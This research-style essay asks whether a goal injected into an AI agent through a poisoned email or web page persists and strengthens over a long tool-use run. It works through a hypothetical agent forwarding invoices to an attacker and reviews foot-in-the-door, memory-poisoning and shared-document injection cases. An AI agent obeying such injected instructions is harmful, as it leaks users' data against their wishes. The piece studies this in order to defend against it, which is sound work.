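# Whether an injected goal persists and strengthens over an AI agent's long run

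## How an injected instruction can carry over from one step to the next

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. Agents search mailboxes, edit code and move money, and much of the text they read comes from strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or email in the hope that the agent will follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. On a long task, the agent may have many steps left after it first obeys. It may return to the user's work or keep serving the attacker, perhaps more readily each time because the text it reads now includes its earlier obedient steps.

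### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes an answer. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so new text is added only at the end. When the prompt nears the limit of what the model can process at once (the context window), Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

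The accumulated text is the agent's transcript, and the part the model can see at a given moment is its context. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, put the loop into a formula. At step $k$ the model draws an action $a_k$ from a probability distribution $\pi(a_k \mid c_{k-1})$, where $c_{k-1}$ is the context so far. The tool returns a result $y_k$. Slightly simplified, the next context is then

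$$c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (r_k, a_k, y_k),$$

where $r_k$ is any reasoning the model wrote before acting and $\oplus$ means "append".

The model's weights do not change during a run (the whole sequence of steps on one task), so at step 6 the model knows about step 5 only from what is in the context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSentry* that each action also updates an external environment of inboxes, files and accounts, which later tool calls will read. Step 5 can therefore affect step 6 only through text in the context or through changes to that environment.

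### Indirect prompt injection

Tool results are the weak point because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the units of text it processes, and a sentence in a stranger's email can look just like one from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that exploit this. The attacker places instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve, rather than addressing the model directly. A poisoned web page has no effect until a search turns it up, while an email goes straight to whatever assistant processes the inbox. Greshake and colleagues likened processing such text to running untrusted code.

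Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context as well as its wording. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that contains the line "Send the completed report to the address below." The line is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is content to report if the user asked for a summary.

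Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in a mailbox, a job of twenty steps. At step 4 the agent opens an email in which an attacker has written that all invoices must also go to an outside address. At step 5 it forwards one there, with fifteen steps left. The attacker's text is the payload, sending invoices to the outside address is the injected goal, and step 5 is a hijacked step because its action serves that goal. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels runs in much the same way, and would call steps 1 to 3 "benign", step 4 the "injection point" and step 5 "hijacked". It also uses the label "failed injection" for a payload that the agent read and refused.

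It matters that this payload asks for *all* invoices. If it asked only for "this invoice", an agent could obey it fully by sending one invoice, and returning to its summaries afterwards would not show resistance.

By the start of step 6, the context now contains the payload, in the tool result from step 4, and a record of the agent obeying it. That record consists of the agent's request to forward the invoice, the mail program's confirmation, and any reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

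### Persistence, strengthening and cause

Three claims about the remaining fifteen steps are easy to run together.

- The injected goal *persists* if it still guides steps taken well after step 5, for instance if the agent forwards a newly opened invoice at step 15.
- It *strengthens* if the chance of another hijacked step rises with the number of hijacked steps already in the transcript. Write $p(n)$ for the chance that the agent forwards the next invoice when the transcript holds $n$ earlier forwards; strengthening means that $p(n)$ goes up with $n$.
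- The agent's own record is the *cause* if taking the earlier forwards out of the transcript, and changing nothing else, would lower that chance.

An injected goal can persist without strengthening. Suppose an agent has the same one-in-five chance of forwarding an invoice at each of its fifteen remaining steps. On average it will forward three more, and the chance that it will forward at least one more is $1 - 0.8^{15} \approx 0.965$. The total number of stolen invoices grows over the run, even though the agent is no more likely to forward one at step 20 than at step 6.

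A rising rate of forwarding doesn't show that the record of earlier forwards caused the rise. Later emails might repeat the injected instruction, or the user's request might have less influence as the context grows. The record can also have an effect without producing a steady rise. For example, one forward might raise the chance of another from 20 to 60 percent, and further forwards might not raise it any more.

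One act of compliance may make the next more likely. *Breaking ReAct Agents*, a 2024 paper on agents that write out a thought before each action, describes a "foot-in-the-door" attack that uses this idea by placing a harmless request before a harmful one. Language models can also pick up patterns from examples in their context without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning, and a transcript with five forwarded invoices contains five examples. But past compliance could also lead an agent to stop, because rereading its own message to an unknown address gives it new evidence that something is wrong.

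### Other explanations of repeated obedience

The simplest alternative explanation is that the injected instruction is still in the context. Under the appending rule above, an instruction that enters at step 4 stays there until something removes it, so the model processes it again before each later decision. Wen and colleagues call this "attack persistence" and point out that it gives the attacker many chances with one message. On this explanation, the agent in the invoice example would be obeying the email anew each time, and its earlier forwards would have no influence on its later ones.

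Some experiments show the agent the injected text repeatedly, which could itself explain why the agent keeps following it. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, working in shifts. From the seventh shift on, each telemetry report included the next instalment of the attacker's message, and once the instalments ran out, the reports repeated the last one until the end. The design is useful because it measures compliance, persistence and self-correction separately. But an agent that keeps the equipment switched off in a late shift has just read the attacker's text again, so the experiment can't show that the agent's record of earlier shifts made it persist.

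An injected instruction can also carry over through the agent's environment, and deleting the payload from the transcript doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. At step 5, the agent might have added the attacker's address to the user's contacts or prompted a reply from the attacker with new demands. Even with no such change, the poisoned email is still in the mailbox, and the agent may open it again. *AgentCanary* (2026) describes web pages and shared documents that an attacker poisons once and that then trigger the attack whenever an agent reads them. Agents can also spread the material themselves. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent followed instructions planted in an editable document and then shared that document with other agents.

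An injected instruction can also carry over through saved memory. If the payload led the agent to store a rule such as "copy every invoice to this address", that rule can return to the context after the original email has gone. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports payloads in memory files that affect later sessions.

Finally, an agent may obey an injected instruction repeatedly even if nothing carries over between steps. The model may simply be unable to resist the payload, and may obey at step 15 for the same reason as at step 5. This explanation is hard to rule out because it can look like strengthening in pooled data. If agents obey half of all payloads at 90 percent of opportunities and the other half at 10 percent, and these rates never change, the chance of a hijacked step is 50 percent at the first opportunity. It is 82 percent among runs that already contain one hijacked step and 89 percent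 among runs with two in a row, because the runs with more hijacked steps are mostly those with the stronger payloads. A researcher who only counted hijacked steps in finished runs would wrongly conclude that each one makes the next more likely.

### An experiment that would separate rereading from self-reinforcement

An experimenter can separate the effect of the payload from the effect of the agent's own hijacked steps by stopping the invoice run just before step 6, saving its state, and continuing it many times from edited copies of the transcript. The copies cover all four combinations of keeping or deleting the payload and keeping or deleting the hijacked steps. For each combination, the experimenter measures the rate $r$ at which the agent forwards further invoices.

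| | Hijacked steps kept | Hijacked steps deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Payload kept | $r_{11}$: the run as it really stood, with both influences present | $r_{10}$: the pull of the payload on an agent with no record of obeying it |
| Payload deleted | $r_{01}$: the pull of the record with no instruction in view | $r_{00}$: forwarding that needs neither |

If rereading the payload explains everything, deleting the agent's record makes no difference, so $r_{11}$ equals $r_{10}$ and $r_{01}$ equals $r_{00}$, and only deleting the payload lowers the rate. If the model never resists the payload, $r_{10}$ would be high. If the record alone sustains the behaviour, only deleting the record lowers the rate, and the agent keeps forwarding invoices after the attacker's email is gone from its context. If $r_{00}$ is well above the rate in a mailbox that no attacker has touched, something outside the edited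 text is contributing to the behaviour, such as a saved rule or another copy of the payload.

A mixed outcome is quite possible. The record might raise the rate while the payload is visible ($r_{11} > r_{10}$) but have no effect once it is gone ($r_{01} = r_{00}$). Past compliance would then be making the payload more credible, and removing the payload would be enough to end the hijacking. If $r_{01}$ exceeds $r_{00}$, removing the payload from the transcript solves only part of the problem, because the record still raises the rate.

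These four cells test the causal claim for a single hijacked step. To test for strengthening, the experimenter keeps the payload in place, varies how many of the agent's earlier forwards the transcript shows (one, two, five or ten), and checks whether the rate rises with that number.

Every copy should start from the same mailbox and saved memory, or more than the transcript will differ. A harmless email or step of similar length should replace each one removed, so that a shorter or broken transcript does not affect the result. Only invoices that the agent has not yet forwarded should count, because an agent with no record of step 5 may well forward that step's invoice again. The hardest problem is that the record contains traces of the payload. The forwarding request names the attacker's address, and the reasoning before it may paraphrase the whole instruction. A version that keeps the tool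 call but drops the reasoning would help to show how much of $r_{01}$ is due to that paraphrase.

Parts of this design already exist. Zhang and colleagues restore a saved state and replay the agent's decision four ways, without executing any tool calls, but they vary the user's request and the injected content while holding the agent's earlier steps fixed. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, come closer to varying the record. They warn that if a filter deletes the payload but leaves the model's "poisoned" reasoning in place, the model may produce the attacker's command again, so their filter blanks out that reasoning too. Comparing the filter with and without the blanking resembles comparing $r_{01}$ with $r_{00}$. But the filter intervenes before the flagged action takes place, so it varies a stated intention to forward the invoice, while the four-cell design varies completed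 forwards.

### Why errors, forged histories and drift are indirect evidence

Much of the research relevant to self-reinforcement involves no injection. Some researchers plant mistakes in a model's history and measure whether it then makes more. This isolates the effect of the history quite cleanly, since there is no injected instruction for the model to reread. But planted mistakes, such as wrong sums, don't advance anyone's goal, so the results may not apply to injected goals. A model that has already sent five invoices to a stranger might refuse to send a sixth even if it would keep repeating arithmetic mistakes, or the reverse, because safety training affects harmful actions far more than careless ones.

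Forged histories come closer in content to a real hijacking, since the planted record can show the model doing something harmful. But the model didn't write that record, and it may be a model that would never have taken the first harmful step. In a real hijacking, the transcript comes from a model that has already complied with an injected instruction once. Tests with forged histories can therefore show that a record of misconduct can lead to more misconduct, but not how often an agent's own record does so after a real injection.

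Studies of drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal or manner over a long run, use histories that the model wrote itself. But many things change together during a run, including the context length and the agent's situation, which complicates these studies. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore distinguish drift that an attacker induces from the unprovoked decline of agents over long interactions, although both are called "agent drift".

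*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to real injections than these lines of work do. It tests whether an agent's behavior in one turn depends on whether it broke or kept a rule in the previous turn, which is close to the causal claim. However, the pressure to break the rule comes from a supposed employee or manager in the conversation. The agent has at least some reason to listen to such a person, but none to listen to a stranger's email found among invoices.

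## What the theory of compounding errors predicts

Well before language models acted as agents, researchers worried that a model's own output could lead it to make mistakes. Their theory covers ordinary mistakes rather than injected goals, but it describes conditions under which one bad step makes later ones more likely.

### Exposure bias

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. In standard training those earlier tokens come from a real text, so they are correct even where the model would have guessed wrong. When the model generates text, it continues from its own guesses. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that an early mistake can put the model in a situation it never met in training, where further mistakes are likely. *Sequence Level Training with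 Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues randomly showed the model either the true previous token or its own prediction at each step of training, and used its predictions more often as training went on. In image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that always trained on its own predictions scored only 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues objected that the method keeps the original next word as the target whatever the model has written so far. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" a second time. They preferred to let the model finish the sequence and reward it for the quality of the result.

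For an agent, the equivalent of training on correct text is training on transcripts of well-conducted runs. If none of those transcripts shows an agent obeying a stranger's email, the model has had no practice at choosing what to do after it has obeyed one. Reinforcement learning on the model's own runs reduces this problem, but only for the kinds of history that occur in those runs. Exposure bias is therefore a reason to expect less reliable behavior after a hijacked step, but not more obedience in particular, since an agent in an unfamiliar situation might equally stop, repeat itself or make some unrelated mistake.

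### Why errors can grow with the square of the run's length

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. Over $T$ steps one might expect $T\epsilon$ mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a much weaker guarantee:

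$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a run and each step costs at most 1.

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, each with a chance of about $\epsilon$. The other comes from the number of mistakes that may follow. After the first mistake, the learner can land in situations that the expert never meets. $\epsilon$ does not measure its behavior there, so it may err at every remaining step. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the naive estimate is 0.1 mistakes and the bound is 10.

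Growth of this kind can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\bigr).$$

Consider a learner that goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ after a correct output and returns to the correct sequence with the same probability after a wrong one. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it makes on average about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and about 18 in 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

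The same paper gives a condition under which growth is only linear. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the run is. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies this analysis to text generation, where $T\epsilon$ is the result if errors don't accumulate and $T^2\epsilon$ is the worst case. A particular model may stay far below the quadratic bound.

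The training method may nevertheless cause some amplification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that when no available model can match the data exactly, the error of a model trained with any next-token objective can grow at least in proportion to sequence length, relative to the error of the best available model. Other learning methods could avoid this in principle.

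In all these results, every departure from the expert counts equally. A run with ten unrelated mistakes scores the same as a run in which the agent forwards ten invoices, although only the second would be evidence of a persisting goal.

### The constant-accuracy model and LeCun's argument

A simpler model gives each step the same chance $p$ of being right, whatever happened before, and treats a single error as fatal. The chance of success after $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

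$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the horizon length. At $s = 0.5$, an accuracy of $p = 0.99$ gives about 69 steps and $p = 0.999$ gives about 693. They draw an optimistic conclusion, that small gains in accuracy buy much longer tasks. They also state that the two assumptions serve only for illustration, and their own experiments found that accuracy falls when a model's history contains errors.

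Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, drew the opposite conclusion in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). He argued that if each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. Because this probability shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, he concluded that language models that write one token after another are "doomed" without a major redesign. At $e = 0.01$, only 37 percent of 100-token answers would be correct. Another version of his slides included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

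The algebra is sound, so critics dispute the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. He proposes fitting both the formula and a model that allows recovery to data on success at different lengths, to see which describes real systems better. The third assumption also makes $e$ hard to define. If $e$ counts every error, it may include many that the model later corrects. If it counts only errors that no continuation could repair, it may be far smaller than the error rate a reader would notice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive a similar product for work in which a checker approves each step before the next begins. They present it as a worst-case guarantee, which a process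 attains if errors that pass the check become irreversible.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant error rate. They argue that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that success mostly depends on getting these $k$ key tokens right:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

with $e_{\text{non}}$ close to zero once there is enough context. If $k$ grows only as fast as $\log n$, reliability declines far more slowly than LeCun's formula implies, and if $k$ stops growing, reliability levels off. They call this a synthesis and not a derivation, and they have no joint measurement of $k$ and the two error rates.

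Their account is less reassuring about persistence. They argue that a mistake on a key token commits the model to a wrong course, and that the text it writes afterward stays consistent with that mistake, so errors cluster. An agent's choice of whether to obey an email it finds among the invoices looks like this kind of decision. Few runs might go wrong, but the ones that did would tend to stay wrong. *World Model Science* (2026) reports similar clustering in agents, whose errors about their surroundings are correlated in time and come in cascades, though the spread of these errors stays bounded.

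*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures error in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier mistake. That is the right choice for some questions about injections. An agent can't take back an invoice that it has emailed to an attacker, so if the user cares whether any invoice ever leaks, one hijacked step is enough to cause the failure. But whether the injected goal persists depends on what the agent does afterward, and the agent can recover.

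### Repeated chances without self-reinforcement

The constant-accuracy model also shows how little it takes for a long run to end in a hijacking. Suppose the payload stays in the context and the agent obeys it with a chance of 2 percent at each step, regardless of what it has done before. (The numbers here and in the two-state model below are illustrative, not measured.) The chance that it obeys at least once in 50 steps is

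$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64,$$

and in 100 steps it is 0.87. About a quarter of the 50-step runs would contain two or more hijacked steps.

An agent like this would look fairly safe in a test that gave it one opportunity to obey an injected instruction. In a test on long tasks, most runs would be hijacked, and the share would rise with task length. So neither repeated obedience nor an attack success rate that rises with task length is evidence that the injected goal reinforces itself.

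### A two-state model with recovery

A slightly richer model lets the agent recover. At each step, an agent that is on task becomes hijacked with probability $h$, and a hijacked agent returns to the task with probability $r$. The constant-accuracy model is the special case $r = 0$, and Kääriäinen's example is the case $h = r = \epsilon$.

If a hijacked agent has a fixed probability $r$ of recovering at each step, a hijacking lasts $1/r$ steps on average. The expected number of hijacked steps then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, not to its square. If the probability of being hijacked at each step is $h = 0.02$ and $r = 0.3$, the agent spends about $h/(h+r)$, or 6 percent, of a long run hijacked.

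Self-reinforcement would make $r$ fall as hijacked steps pile up. Write $r_k$ for the chance of recovery after the $k$-th hijacked step in a row. The share of hijacked runs that have not recovered after $n$ such chances is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - r_k).$$

| Chances to recover | Still hijacked if $r_k = 0.3$ | Still hijacked if $r_k = 0.3/k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 3% | 38% |
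| 100 | practically none | 19% |

Both versions start with a 30 percent chance of recovery. In the first, the chance that the next step is also hijacked stays at 70 percent, so the goal persists for a while without strengthening. In the second, that chance climbs to 97 percent by the tenth step.

Finding the right-hand column in real data wouldn't show that hijacked steps reinforce one another. The same curve would appear if each run had its own fixed recovery chance, and these chances varied between runs according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7, whose mean is 0.3. Runs with higher chances tend to recover earlier, so the recovery rate among the runs still hijacked falls as exactly $0.3/k$. Pooling strong and weak payloads causes the same problem, which editing the transcript can avoid.

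The actual recovery rate may be much lower than 0.3 per step. *ReflectPO* (2026) analyzes runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. A stronger model judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them. The agent recovered from 18.74 percent of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.19 percent of the runs that contained errors. If ten steps remained after each error, a constant $r$ of about 0.02 would produce the 18.74 percent figure. But these were ordinary errors, and recovery from hijacking could be more or less common. A malformed tool call often returns an error message, which gives the agent a reason to change course, whereas a mail program reports a forwarded invoice as a success. Safety training against harmful actions, however, may make recovery from hijacking more likely.

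Evidence of a mistake in the transcript doesn't guarantee recovery either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from systems of several cooperating agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures can't be used to estimate $r$. They do give some reason to doubt that an agent will stop merely because it can reread its own message to an unknown address.

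### Evidence that language models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues presented the best-known experimental challenge to exposure bias in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later published as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021). They reasoned that if a model's own errors degrade its later text, it should write noticeably better when continuing real text than when continuing its own. They trained a language model on Wikipedia, gave it opening passages of both kinds, and compared the next 20 tokens. Real passages improved the automatic quality scores by only about 1 percent, and the gap did not widen as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, saw quality gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 points, which also showed no clear growth.

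He and colleagues then deliberately shuffled the words of real passages, which lowered the model's BLEU score more, by about 6 percent for 20 tokens and 10 percent for 60. But the drop shrank as the model wrote more text after the shuffled passage. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias. In the two-state model, this means $r$ was large enough to keep errors from accumulating.

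However, the model mainly recovered fluency. One test article was about an Australian air marshal. After a passage of random words that included "Canterbury", the model wrote grammatical sentences but didn't return to the air marshal. It wrote instead about a party official in "New Canterbury City" who had died of cancer of the left foot. An agent that kept forwarding invoices in flawless English would pass this kind of test. As He and colleagues also note, a model that ignored its history altogether would pass easily, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that a model can notice and correct a mistake.

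Their conclusion is contested even for ordinary text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* compares the accumulation of errors with the bounds from imitation learning, and finds that errors do build up during generation and make the text worse.

### When errors stay bounded

Newer theory looks for conditions under which errors settle at some level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's next-token probabilities lay from those of a stronger reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. They describe this divergence $D_t$ at turn $t$ by

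$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder of the goal. If $g_t$ becomes negative when $D_t$ is high, divergence settles around an equilibrium $D^*$. In their experiments, which included models playing customers in simulated service conversations, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for one model from 20.4 to 17.6.

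The evidence for a restoring force is that divergence tended to fall after turns when it was high. This evidence is weak because short, noisy series tend to show that pattern even without a restoring force, and one of the two tasks lasted only eight turns.

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, cumulative distortion grows at most linearly over a run of tool calls. This limit is weak on its own, since the distortion at each step can't exceed 1. A stronger result caps the total influence of a single error on all later queries at $\alpha/(1-\beta B)$. This is the sum of a geometric series, which is finite only if $\beta B$ is below 1, meaning that an error's influence shrinks at each step. Dongre and colleagues likewise assume a factor $\lambda < 1$ when they derive their bound on the distance from equilibrium. Strong self-reinforcement would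 mean a factor of 1 or more, so these theorems can't rule it out for injected goals. Experiments are needed to determine whether the factor is below 1 after a hijacked step.

An agent's divergence from correct behavior can stay bounded without the agent returning to the user's task. For example, an agent that forwards every invoice it opens from step 5 to step 20 may diverge by a stable amount, because its equilibrium is the hijacked state.

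## Experiments that plant mistakes in a model's own history

Before researchers began planting mistakes in models' histories, a similar experiment used unedited outputs to study what models write after a wrong first word.

### Snowballing hallucinations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time and explained their answer afterward. ChatGPT was right on 40 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17 percent. The models followed their wrong answers with false justifications. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677.

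The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session. ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many of these claims did not come from ignorance. Once "No" is in the context, a coherent continuation has to support it, so the model produces a falsehood that it would reject if asked separately. Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but 95 percent of the remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model would reject if asked separately.

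The new session changed the question as well as the history. "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" is easier than "Is 9,677 prime?", which may account for part of the difference. The effect also occurs within a single answer, where later sentences justify earlier ones. An agent that has forwarded an invoice might likewise defend doing so without becoming more likely to forward the next one.

### The running-sum experiment

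Sinha and colleagues edited the history itself. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In the simplest version, the user names one word $k_t$ at each turn $t$, and the model adds its number $D[k_t]$ to a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t].$$

The model doesn't need a plan or outside knowledge. Its answer counts as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A mistake at turn 10 therefore doesn't automatically make the answer at turn 11 wrong, so a falling score means the model is making new mistakes.

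All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, still made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns, but they had trouble when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

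The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen fraction $q$ of which were wrong. If $A_t(q)$ is the accuracy at turn $t$ after such a history, and $A_1$ the accuracy at the first turn, the total decline by turn 100 splits into two parts:

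$$A_1 - A_{100}(q) = \underbrace{A_1 - A_{100}(0)}_{\text{long context}} + \underbrace{A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(q)}_{\text{self-conditioning}}.$$

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a flawless history, and it fell further as $q$ rose. The drop after a flawless history mostly disappeared in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 in that condition, but they still lost accuracy as planted mistakes became more common. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same origin. A model that is good at continuing the pattern in its context will also continue a pattern of mistakes, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

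For ordinary mistakes, this is good evidence of strengthening and of its cause, because the histories had the same length and format but differed in how many answers were wrong. The planted totals made the model more likely to give a wrong total, but didn't push it toward any particular one.

Sinha and colleagues also tried asking models to check the last total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns worked better, and showing it fewer turns kept it accurate for longer. This remedy suits the running sum because the model needs only the last total from its past answers, whereas an agent usually needs more.

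Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in realistic tasks by reading another group's notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are weak evidence of a causal effect, because an agent that can't solve a task may also repeat the same mistake. Nobody edited these histories to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

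### A planted error that persists without strengthening

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up on this work with a task that distinguishes different kinds of error. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the code if it had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps. Accuracy in copying and adding showed no clear decline. But the chance of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it.

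This rise seems to have causes other than self-reinforcement, though it is easily mistaken for it. Some duplicates came 150 or 300 steps after the original, which could only happen late in a run, and the model missed many of these. When duplicates came 5 or 40 steps after the original, it missed no more of them late in the run than it had earlier. It also began to flag new codes as duplicates, possibly because it had seen so many codes by then. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, though this result rests on five late errors on each of two machines.

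Serval then planted a single mistake by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

The planted error persisted because it was in the record, but it did not strengthen. The model kept adding one correctly, so the count stayed wrong by the same amount, and the running-sum experiment's scoring rule would count each later step as correct. Some of this persistence comes from following instructions, since the task requires the model to carry the previous count forward. An agent that has forwarded one invoice has no such instruction from its user to forward more.

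A single correction was less reliable than a repeated one. In another of Serval's experiments, a block of irrelevant text before each record led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. A reminder of the exact count before every record prevented all the errors, while neutral text of the same length did not. Serval also gave 15 runs a single reminder just after the first error. Five never returned to the correct count, and four returned for at least five steps and then went wrong again. The experimenter supplied the correct count each time, so the model didn't have to discover that it had made a mistake.

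### Wrong turns in conversation

Mistakes that models make themselves may have different effects from planted ones. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied such mistakes in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They split instructions, such as a math problem or a request for code, into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Scores were on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into one message lowered scores by only about 5 percent, so the rewording did not cause most of the drop.

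The models' best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. Laban and Hayashi concluded that models do not recover after a wrong turn. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the losses to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability.

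One of Laban and Hayashi's comparisons nearly isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 out of 100 when it received all the pieces of a task in a single message. It scored 76.6 when it received them one by one and then all together in a final message. Since that final message contained everything it needed, the 14-point loss must have come from the earlier conversation. The cause could be the model's own premature answers or just the extra text.

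Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested these two possibilities separately. They replayed almost 3,000 such conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, whereas receiving the instructions in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by 0.14 to 0.22. On a smaller sample, neutral replies as long as the originals had almost the same effect as short ones, so the gain did not come from shortening the context.

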